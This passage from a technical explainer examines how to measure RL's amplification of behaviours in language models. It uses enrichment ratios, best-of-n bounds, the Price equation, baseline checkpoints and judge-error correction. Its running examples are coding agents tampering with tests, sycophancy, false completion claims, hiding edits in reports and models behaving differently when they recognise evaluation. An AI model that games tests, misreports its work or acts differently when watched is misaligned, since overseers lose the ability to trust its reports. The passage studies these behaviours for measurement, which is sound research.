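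Without carry-over or noise, each response's growth would depend only on its own reward, and the model would pass through the KL optima in order, with training length corresponding to 1/β. With carry-over, growth also depends on what the model learns elsewhere. A model that learns to tamper on hard prompts may begin to tamper on easy ones, where the single-prompt formula predicts only a small increase. It may also learn general coding skills that make honest passes more common everywhere and reduce the advantage of tampering. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline. A measured ratio far above it suggests that something other than filtering on that prompt contributed to the increase.

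### A bound for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs no training, although developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the responses it selects.

Best-of-n can't enrich any behavior by more than a factor of n. The selected response can show the behavior only if at least one of the n draws does. If each draw shows it with probability p₀, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, which is at most n · p₀. The bound doesn't depend on the grader, so it holds even if the grader rewards only tampering. It also holds for the average over any set of prompts, because it holds for each prompt.

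On the hard prompt, best-of-8 with ties broken at random raises tampering from 1% to about 7.5%, close to the maximum of 8%. Best-of-100 raises it to about 44%. On the easy prompt, best-of-8 already reaches 2.4%, near the limit of 2.5%, because at least one of eight attempts nearly always passes.

The bound is useful for ruling out explanations. If tampering rises from 0.2% to 3%, one round of best-of-8 selection can't be the whole cause, because it could have raised the rate to at most 1.6%. Repeated rounds can exceed the single-round bound because each one starts from the enriched model that the last one produced. Five rounds of best-of-4, with fine-tuning on the selected responses after each, can enrich a behavior by a factor of at most 4⁵, or 1,024, if the model learns to reproduce exactly the distribution it trains on. RL also resamples from an updated model at every step, so groups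 of eight can produce far more than eightfold enrichment over a whole run.

### The Price equation

Given a reward, the KL formula predicts where training will end. The Price equation instead accounts for the difference between two checkpoints. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. Soubki and colleagues derived it for language models and then tested it on GRPO.

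Each pair of a prompt and a response has a trait score s. For sycophancy, the score could be 1 if the response is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The trait level T is the average score over the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, so for a yes/no trait it is the fraction of responses that show the trait. Each pair also has a weight ω, which is the response's probability under the new checkpoint divided by its probability under the old one. A response that became twice as likely has a weight of 2.

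Write E for an average over the old checkpoint's responses. The average weight, E[ω], is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. (This assumes that the new checkpoint writes nothing to which the old one gave a probability of exactly zero.) The new trait level is E[ω · s_new], since multiplying by ω turns an average over old responses into an average over new ones. The change in the trait level is therefore

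ΔT = E[ω · s_new] − E[s_old]

= E[ω · s_old] − E[s_old] + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

= Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω · Δs]

The last step holds because covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and E[ω] is 1.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the responses that became more likely tend to have higher trait scores. The transmission term captures changes in the score of the same response. It is zero for a trait defined by the text alone, because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever checkpoint wrote it. Transmission matters when researchers measure something inside the model, such as the strength of an internal feature while it writes. Training may change how the model represents that feature, which gives the same text a different score. Switching to a new judge between the two checkpoints would also produce a transmission term, and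 researchers might mistake the judge's leniency for a change in the model.

For a yes/no behavior, the average weight among the responses that show it equals the enrichment ratio. The selection term is the old rate × (enrichment ratio − 1), which is the rate difference. On the hard prompt, in the limit of no penalty, every passing response has a weight of about 50 and every failing response has a weight of zero. With an old rate of 1%, the selection term is 1% × (50.3 − 1), or about 49 percentage points.

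The equation follows from definitions, so it holds for any kind of training, including SFT. It doesn't contain the reward. A positive covariance means that probability moved towards responses with the trait, which could have happened because of the reward, carry-over from other prompts, or chance. Inferring the reward's role from such changes requires further assumptions.

The equation gives researchers a second way to measure a change. They sample responses from the old checkpoint, score them for the trait, and run the same texts through both checkpoints to get their probabilities. The covariance between weights and scores then estimates the change without any samples from the new checkpoint. The calculation also shows how much each response contributed to the change, so researchers can read the ones that contributed most. The method works best when the two checkpoints are close together.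 After a long stretch of training, a few responses may have enormous weights and dominate the estimate, and the old checkpoint may never have written the responses that contribute most to the change.

### Traits that hitchhike

Soubki and colleagues use the selection term to define a hitchhiker trait as one that the reward doesn't explicitly target, but for which the covariance between weight and trait score, averaged over all the updates in a run, is not zero. If the average is positive, the trait is a positive hitchhiker and training has amplified it, while a negative average means that training has suppressed it. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959 onwards. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

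They distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking and argue that hitchhiking can amplify bad behavior even when the reward is correct. The definition is loose in one respect, because almost any trait in a finite run will have an average covariance slightly above or below zero by chance. Calling a trait a hitchhiker is therefore useful only if the same change is shown to recur across seeds.

Their first experiment uses a table as the policy instead of a language model. The table has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, making 8,192 prompt-action pairs, and the policy starts by choosing every action with equal probability. Each pair has a hidden quality that alone determines the probability of reward. Each pair also either has or lacks a trait that does not affect the reward. The researchers set how strongly the trait correlates with quality and how common it is initially, then trained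 the table for 2,000 GRPO updates with no KL penalty.

Averaged over five seeds, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. Correlation alone was enough to change the trait's frequency, even though the trait had no effect on reward. The Price equation necessarily reproduced this change, because the table was small enough for the researchers to calculate every term exactly. The researchers also note that a trait no action displays can't change in frequency, however well it would have correlated with reward.

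The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and arithmetic questions with suggested answers. A typical prompt asks for (36 + 22) × 6, offers four options and adds that another person suggested D. The model has to answer with one letter. The researchers rewarded only correct letters and varied how often the suggestion was correct in training (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time). They also trained a control without suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and they ran every condition with three seeds.

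To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 512 other questions, each in two versions that suggested different wrong answers. They then compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested the other one. This separates the influence of the suggestion from ordinary mistakes, since a model that is merely bad at arithmetic will choose that answer about equally often in both versions.

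In the 50%, 75% and 90% conditions, the models came to follow almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and no-suggestion conditions, changing the suggestion still had almost no effect at the end of training. The Price estimate, summed over the run, differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion completely determines the answer.

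The number of options probably explains where the threshold fell. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. A model that can't do the sum without writing out the steps gains nothing by copying suggestions that are also right 25% of the time, and it loses reward by copying those that are right 10% of the time. Copying suggestions that are right half the time doubles its reward. On this reading, sycophancy was a way of earning reward, while the trait in the table only happened to accompany it. Both fit the definition of a hitchhiker because neither reward refers to the trait. The difference matters to a developer, who could prevent the sycophancy without changing the reward, by changing the prompts so that suggestions carry no information.

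The third experiment tracked features inside a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, for 20 RL steps with a small KL penalty. They followed 15 of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder on the model's twelfth layer: the five whose activity correlated most positively with reward before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with a correlation near zero. A response's score for a feature was the feature's highest activation in the text.

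Only the layers after the twelfth were trained, so the same text always produced the same activity at the measured layer, which made the transmission term zero. Features that had correlated positively with reward generally became more active, those that had correlated negatively generally became less active, and neutral ones stayed near their starting levels overall. Across three seeds, the changes predicted by the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes from one checkpoint to the next, with a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be a perfect match.

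This is good evidence that the estimate works with a realistic number of samples, at least for small models and short runs. It provides little evidence about transmission, which the design excluded. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the early layers may be impractical in real training, where a feature's direction could rotate as the model changes. Auditors tracking an internal feature through such a run would have to confirm at each checkpoint that they are still measuring the same feature.

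A suggested remedy for unwanted hitchhikers is to subtract a penalty, λ times the trait score, from the reward. The KL formula can be used to estimate how large λ has to be. On the hard prompt with β = 0.2 and no penalty, tampering becomes 37.7 times as frequent as in the base model. With λ = 0.5 it is still about 4.7 times as frequent, because a rigged pass gets more reward than an honest failure. With λ = 1 a rigged pass gets no more reward than a failure, and tampering falls to about 0.4 times its original rate. These figures hold only if the scoring function detects every case of tampering. Undetected tampering keeps its full reward and gains part of the probability that detected tampering loses.

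### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

The Price equation can't forecast the effect of a training step, because calculating ω requires probabilities from the checkpoint that the step produces. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism for this reason. A forecast would need an additional assumption about how the covariance will change, which physicists call a closure.

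One candidate model assumes that training reweights each response according only to its own reward. The log odds of a behavior then change at a rate equal to the average reward of responses with the behavior minus the average reward of those without it. If that difference stayed constant, the log odds would change linearly, and a few early checkpoints would be enough to predict later values. Reflection AI's forecasts also use log odds.

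However, this gap in average reward rarely stays constant. On the hard prompt, tampering starts with an average reward of 1, compared with 0.01 for everything else. As failures disappear, the average for everything else rises towards 1, and training favors tampering less. The features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base leveled off in a similar way. Most of their change happened in the first three to five steps, while the model's accuracy on the training problems kept improving. Extrapolating linearly from the first three steps would have badly overestimated where the features ended up.

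Some aspects of RL seem predictable from its early stages. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters develops almost linearly. Extrapolating from a short early window made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. That performance doesn't establish whether an extrapolated model would flatter or tamper as often as a fully trained one, since two models with almost the same accuracy can differ several-fold in a behavior that appears in 1% of responses.

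Forecasts must also account for traits that are useful on many different tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader rewards, over habits that score well without that reasoning. In the toy model, a trait that is initially very rare can come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against task diversity, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires about the same multiplicative increase in diversity to compensate. A plausible reason is that reward on every task reinforces a general strategy, while a habit suited to one task is reinforced only on that task. The single-prompt formula omits this effect. The post presents the result as a hypothesis about real models, and the result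 depends on the toy model's assumptions about how tasks share what the model learns.

A covariance also combines the effects of everything that made a trait more or less common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several RL pipelines. Van der Weij and colleagues want measurements that can settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and they hope that identifying the pressure behind a misaligned trait will let developers remove its cause.

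## What counts as "before", and whether the behavior was already there

An enrichment ratio compares a finished model with a "before" model. There are usually several candidates for "before", and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a finished model falsely claims to have completed a task in 6% of its responses, and researchers measure the same behavior at four earlier points in its training.

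| Earlier model | Its rate | Finished model's rate divided by this rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, before midtraining | 2% | 3.0 |
| Base model, after midtraining | 3% | 2.0 |
| After SFT | 12% | 0.5 |
| After DPO, where RL began | 8% | 0.75 |

False claims are twice as common in the finished model as in the base model. But SFT quadrupled the rate, and DPO and RL then each lowered it. Only the last row isolates RL, because every other comparison includes at least one other training stage. The base model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of post-training as a whole.

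Published results show the same problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly a description of a source's methods influenced Olmo 3's evaluation of the source. The effect was 0.61 after SFT, 0.50 after DPO and 0.61 after RL. A study would report no change if it used the SFT model as "before", but a rise of about a fifth if it used the DPO model.

RL may also contribute very little to a large overall change. In a test of recall from the prompt, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times out of 400 as a base model and 48 times after post-training. SFT accounted for 136 of the 146 failures removed, DPO for 9 and RL for 1. The paper warns that comparing stages doesn't isolate the effect of a training objective, since each stage also uses its own data.

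### Checkpoints that allow the comparison

The models in many published "before and after RL" pairs differ by more than RL. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models on tasks where a model can score well by cheating. The later model in each pair cheated more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The smallest rise was between two Olmo 3 models. The earlier one had gone through SFT on the reasoning of two RL-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it may have picked up some of their habits. The later one had gone through DPO as well as RL.

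At least two of the other pairs also differ by more than RL. QwQ-32B went through SFT on reasoning examples before its RL, and DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, not from the finished V3 in the comparison. The four results agree in direction, which is some evidence that reasoning training as a whole encourages cheating, but they don't show how much of the rise RL caused.

The Allen Institute's models are the best ones for a cleaner test. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Olmo 3 and for four sizes of OLMo 2, and SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. RL comes after DPO in these families, so the right "before" is the DPO checkpoint, except for Olmo 3 RL-Zero, where it is the base model. The developers also published checkpoints from during the RL-Zero coding run, so researchers can follow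 a behavior over 2,400 steps.

A checkpoint's name may not show what training it has had. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" model from each family. For Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and two other families, the aligned model is the DPO release, which has had no RL. InternLM2 has two public 7B models that could be mistaken for the base. One had additional pretraining, and the SFT model was trained from the other.

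### Prompt format

Post-training adapts a model to a chat template, the fixed pattern of markers and role labels around each message. A base model has not had this training, so the measured rate of a behavior in it depends on how researchers present the question.

The prompt format can greatly change a base model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks using several prompt formats. It averaged 0.0% with the template used for DeepSeek-R1, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 38.2% with the bare question. An RL model that scored 40% could therefore seem to have gained 40 points or about 2, depending on the format used to test the base model. Liu and colleagues also found that a mismatched template can destroy reasoning ability that RL then rebuilds, so some of the early improvement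 in a run may be recovery from the damage done by the template.

Rates of bad behavior are affected as well. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice overlooks what the user needs. In OLMo 2 7B, this rate fell from 35.2% in the base model to 24.8% after SFT. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to answer at all. On one group of prompts, the rate fell from 91.4% to 31.4%, which the paper attributes to the base model continuing the text instead of answering. On prompts designed to trap a model into bad advice, the rate barely moved, from 30.8% to 28.5%.

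A reasonable procedure is to try several templates on the base model, choose the one that produces the highest share of real answers, and report the behavior's rate under every template. Liu and colleagues chose templates this way, using a language model to judge whether each response was an answer or a continuation. Researchers have to choose the template before they look at the behavior, or they can pick the one that gives the ratio they hoped for.

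Putting a few worked examples in the prompt also gets a base model to answer, but the examples influence more than the format. Four honest answers in the prompt probably make a fifth honest answer more likely. No template yields the base model's "true" rate, because the model has no default way of being an assistant. If RL began from an SFT or DPO checkpoint, researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by using that checkpoint as the baseline. For runs that start from the base model, they can only report the range of rates across templates.

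### What the pretraining text already contains

Recent web text includes chatbot transcripts, fiction about rogue AI and technical papers on reward hacking, and a base model could learn a behavior from any of these before post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such text by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their data about AI. They then had each model choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios, and averaged the results over eight prompt formats. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs, at about 1% of the data, raised it to 51%, and adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

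These documents were written to match the scenarios. On scenarios without matching documents, the stories about well-behaved AIs still worked (6%, against 40% for ordinary text), but the stories about misbehaving AIs had no effect.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. Misaligned choices became rarer in the models that had made them most often and slightly more common in the model that had started at 9%. Whether the same post-training enriched or depleted the behavior therefore depended on the starting model. The training included no RL and the test was multiple choice, but there is no obvious reason why the starting point wouldn't matter for RL too.

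Where the training data are public, researchers can search them for transcripts and descriptions of the behavior. They can also measure the behavior during pretraining, since Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released thousands of intermediate checkpoints with *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Neither method proves that a particular kind of text caused the behavior. Removing the text and training again provides much stronger evidence, as does adding documents about a specific hack before RL, but each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours. Outsiders can't do any of this for most commercial models.

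### Skill and inclination

If RL makes a model better at finding the test files, tampering may increase even if the model has become less inclined to tamper.

Suppose a coding agent reaches the test files in 10% of its runs before RL and tampers with them in 30% of those, for an overall tampering rate of 3%. After RL, it reaches them in 60% of runs and tampers with them in 15% of those, for an overall rate of 9%. The enrichment ratio of 3 is the product of a sixfold increase in access and a halving of tampering given access. Someone reviewing the agent's code needs to know the overall rate of 9%, while a developer looking for a fault in the reward would want the two factors separately.

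Even the second factor measures inclination imperfectly, because the few runs in which the weaker model reached the files were probably on easier tasks, where it had less need to cheat. Comparing the models only on tasks where both reached the files reduces this bias, but may leave very few tasks.

Another approach is to use tasks on which cheating takes almost no skill. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and states which wrong answer the grader will score most highly, so a model can cheat by writing one letter. Other tests in the same set require more skill, and some of the models from before reasoning training made so little progress on a data-entry task that they had no chance to cheat.

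Across the four pairs, cheating rose by an average of 43% in the non-coding evaluations and 301% in the coding ones, which included data entry. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the models' RL was in coding environments. Greater skill may also explain part of the difference, because in the other two coding evaluations a cheating solution still has to pass all the legitimate tests. Evaluations with easy exploits avoid this problem, but they can't detect hacks that only a skilled model could carry out.

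Researchers could also give both models the same half-finished run, with the test file already open, and count what each does next. Both models then have equal access to the file. But neither model wrote the first half of the run, and the RL model might rarely reach that point on its own.

### Recognizing a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being evaluated. If RL makes this recognition more common, the difference between the models before and after RL combines a change in behavior with a change in how often the model treats the prompt as a test.

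Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed this through the training of Olmo 3. They sampled answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and a judge scored each answer for signs that the model thought it was under evaluation. The share with any sign was:

| | Base | SFT | DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
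| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

In both models, signs of test awareness increased most during SFT, and RL increased them further, especially in the larger model. The judge called nearly all of these signs weak or ambiguous. Explicit remarks about a test, or attempts to adapt to one, were no more common after RL than in the base model.

However, Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, and this direction was already present in the base models. The separation improved at SFT and then stayed about the same. On individual prompts, the internal signal hardly agreed with what the models wrote, so discarding the answers that mention a test would probably leave many in which the model recognized the test without saying so.

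The resulting bias can go in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers increased or reduced test awareness inside models, and the effects on safety-related behavior varied in both size and direction. If recognizing a test makes a model more careful, a real rise in deception could be measured as no change, or even as a fall. The paper also describes a model trained to mark the prompts it takes for tests without saying so in its reasoning. Researchers can use such a model to check whether a detection method finds unspoken recognition.

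The best protection is to use prompts taken from real use or, failing that, prompts that closely resemble it. Researchers can also suppress the internal signal in both models and measure the behavior again. But Heidari and colleagues found that intervening on this signal had a larger effect at each successive training stage, so the same intervention affects the RL model more than its predecessor. Strong interventions can also damage a model's answers, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned nothing.

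### Does RL amplify behaviors or create them?

Once researchers have chosen the right starting checkpoint and dealt with these problems as well as they can, they can check whether the behavior appears in the starting model's samples. If it does, RL amplified something already there. If it never appears, RL may have created it, or it may have been too rare to show up in a sample of that size.

Researchers argued about this throughout 2025, mostly using mathematics problems. The argument that RL amplifies existing behavior starts from the fact that a response the model never samples can't earn a reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this argument with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with k in the hundreds measures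 how many problems the model can solve at all.

RL models did better at small k, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues used true base models for mathematics, but for code and images they used the fine-tuned models that RL had started from. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard grade-school problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

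Accuracy can rise while reach falls. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and after RL it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 5% to about 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model is almost certain to solve both, whereas the RL model has only a 23% chance of solving the second.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. On a competition with harder questions, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the RL model could. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

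In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known data, so they knew what the base models had seen. The data included worked solutions in several recognizable formats. In one case, the base model wrote 28% of its solutions as short programs in a format called TinyGSM and 62% in another code format. After RL that rewarded only correct answers, nearly all its solutions were in TinyGSM, an enrichment ratio of about 3.5.

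When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but RL amplified that format instead of TinyGSM, even though TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. The finished model also performed worse. The outcome also depended on model size. Models with 150 million parameters usually ended up using TinyGSM, while those with 1 billion tended to write solutions in ordinary language. RL can amplify a behavior that is neither the most common nor the most successful in the starting model, so sampling that model gives only a rough forecast of what RL will amplify.

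The main reply was that the RL runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported problems that the starting model failed in every attempt and the RL model solved. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result concerns what RL added to a distilled reasoning model, not to a base model.

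*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts. It also learned a family of arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from the RL data. This shows that RL can teach a model to combine skills in ways that were absent from the RL data, although similar sums may well have appeared in pretraining.

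### What thinking models learn

More recently, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). For each reasoning habit, such as checking a result or backtracking, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that brings out the habit. The base model then wrote the solution, while signals from the reasoning model determined when to apply each adjustment.

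For models trained purely with RL, adjusting around 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores. For models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the same method recovered about 11%. The result suggests that RL mostly taught the models when to use behaviors they already had. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because Venhoff and colleagues fitted the adjustments to the reasoning model's text.

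Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RL models trained from it. RL had barely changed the probabilities at more than 83% of positions in one model's responses and more than 98% in the other's. They then generated responses with the base model, but used the second RL model's token wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, fewer than 4%, raised accuracy on competition problems from 8% to 25%, the RL model's level. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the RL model's responses lowered accuracy to 8%.

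Even where the probabilities had changed a lot, the RL model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. In the model that had changed more, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. At the level of single tokens, this looks like reweighting. But the base model might still rarely have written the whole response, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over its length.

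### When small changes add up to a new behavior

Suppose a task takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of attempts. Making each step 2.3 times as likely to succeed therefore makes completing the task 69 times as likely.

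Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RL can create abilities by strengthening existing skills. They trained models with RL on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. Before RL, one model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, it solved 22.6% of them in at least one attempt in eight. RL had rewarded only single operations, so a behavior can become more common even if the model never produces the complete behavior during training.

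Whether these abilities seem new depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but would succeed about five times in 2,000. Most of the starting models in this experiment had been instruction-tuned, so the experiment is better evidence about what RL adds to instruction-tuned models than about what it adds to base models.

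The distinction matters more on longer tasks. In a 20-step task, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the success rate of the whole task from about one in a million to one in eight. Each step became less than twice as likely to succeed, yet no realistic amount of sampling from the starting model would have revealed the behavior. Training could in this way produce an agent that finds the test files, works out what they check, edits them and hides the edit in its report, even though each step looks ordinary.

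A definition of "new" has to include a sampling budget. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so without a budget almost nothing would count as new. A workable rule is to call a behavior new if the starting checkpoint, given a suitable prompt format, doesn't produce it in a stated number of attempts, but the RL checkpoint produces it regularly.

To find out how the behavior arose, researchers can break it into steps and test whether the starting model takes each step when the earlier ones are already completed. If the model often takes each step, RL probably combined and strengthened existing tendencies. If it almost never takes one of them, that step is the best candidate for something RL added.

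## Errors in labeling, sampling and testing

In the running example, a model tampers with its tests in 4 of 2,000 responses before RL and in 60 of 2,000 afterwards, a fifteenfold rise. That figure is reliable only if the judge labeled all 4,000 responses correctly and another batch would give similar counts. Attributing the rise to the reward also requires that a second RL run would have had much the same effect. If the researchers checked fifty behaviors and reported the one that changed most, the ratio is probably too high.

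### How a judge distorts the ratio

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean responses it wrongly flags. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate sounds accurate, but it gives these results on the example:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| True cases in 2,000 responses | 4 | 60 |
| True cases flagged, on average | 3.6 | 54 |
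| Clean responses flagged, on average | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Measured rate | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The fifteenfold rise now looks like a doubling because false alarms add about two percentage points to both rates. Before RL, they outnumber real cases by eleven to one. The rate difference barely changes (2.5 points instead of 2.8). For a rare behavior, false alarms distort the ratio far more than missed cases do. A judge that missed half of all tampering but never raised a false alarm would count 2 cases before RL and 30 after, and the ratio would still be 15.

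A judge's errors can also make tampering appear to increase when it hasn't. Suppose neither model ever tampers, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the starting model's responses and 3% of the RL model's. The result would look like a threefold enrichment. This could easily happen if RL makes responses longer and adds more talk about tests, because the judge then has more passages to misread. Hiding which model wrote each response keeps the judge from looking harder for tampering in the RL model's work, but it doesn't solve this problem because the texts still differ.

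Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how large such a mismatch can be. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen because both were much less reliable on Gemma's answers. The two models come from different companies, and the judges were grading correctness rather than labeling behaviors. A model and its RL checkpoint probably resemble each other more, but whether a judge is equally reliable on both still needs to be checked.

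Automatic checks make mistakes too. In a benchmark of 696 contradictory coding tasks, Khursheed and colleagues found that editing the tests had broken 120 of the test files, for instance by preventing them from compiling. A model that tried to cheat on one of these tasks would often have failed, and its cheating would not have been counted, so they excluded the broken tasks for every model.

### Correcting the labels

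If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can work backwards from the measured rate. Let θ be the true rate, p the share of responses the judge flags, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The flagged responses are the true cases it catches plus the clean ones it wrongly flags:

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

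Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it converts the measured 4.6% back to 3%, since (0.0464 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.03, and the measured 2.2% back to 0.2%.

Researchers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labeled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates as well as in p. It also shows how to divide a labeling budget between responses with the behavior and responses without it. For the judge in the example, when the true rate is 3%, the best split under the paper's variance formula is about 15 labeled clean responses for every labeled case of tampering.

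The correction is unreliable when the behavior is rare, because it subtracts a number almost as large as the measurement. Suppose people label 200 clean responses to estimate the false-positive rate. They should find about 4 false alarms, but could easily find 2 or 6, which would put the rate at 1% or 3%. An estimate of 1% gives a corrected tampering rate of 1.3% before RL and an enrichment ratio of about 3, while an estimate of 3% makes the corrected rate before RL negative.

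For rare behaviors, having people read every response the judge flags usually takes less work. In the example, they would read about 136 of the 4,000 responses. Removing the false alarms leaves 3.6 and 54 cases on average, so the ratio is 15 again. The 10% of cases the judge misses don't change the ratio as long as it misses the same share for both models. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses is a poor way to check this, since only about 6 of the 1,907 unflagged responses after RL contain tampering. Planting known cases among both models' responses and counting how many the judge catches would be more informative.

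The human readers should also work without seeing the judge's label. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 305 coding transcripts this way, with help from a language model, and the audit agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of them. About a fifth of the transcripts contained a shortcut such as test tampering, so a 3% error rate does little harm. If a behavior appeared in only 0.2% of responses, the same error rate would produce more labeling errors than there are real cases. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report sensitivity and false-positive rate separately.

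Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than a direct count, where one is possible, because both models can make the same mistakes. Khursheed and colleagues had judges from other model families rescore samples from four of their main measures. Agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain their results. When Kempf and colleagues compared two Gemini versions, their judge found a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, close to the 13.2-point difference from a direct count. For tampering, comparing the test file before and after each run will catch most direct edits.

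Measuring the judge's accuracy once and applying the same correction to both models can make the estimated gap between them less accurate. In Fiedler's biology case, the true gap was +4.8 points, but the shared correction moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 with one judge and from −11.5 to −21.8 with the other. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1 (Youden's J), which is smaller for worse judges, so a worse judge amplifies any mismatch between the models more. On mathematics questions, the shared correction produced a false gap of 5.7 to 8.9 points, even though the two models were nearly tied and the judges' accuracy on them didn't differ significantly.

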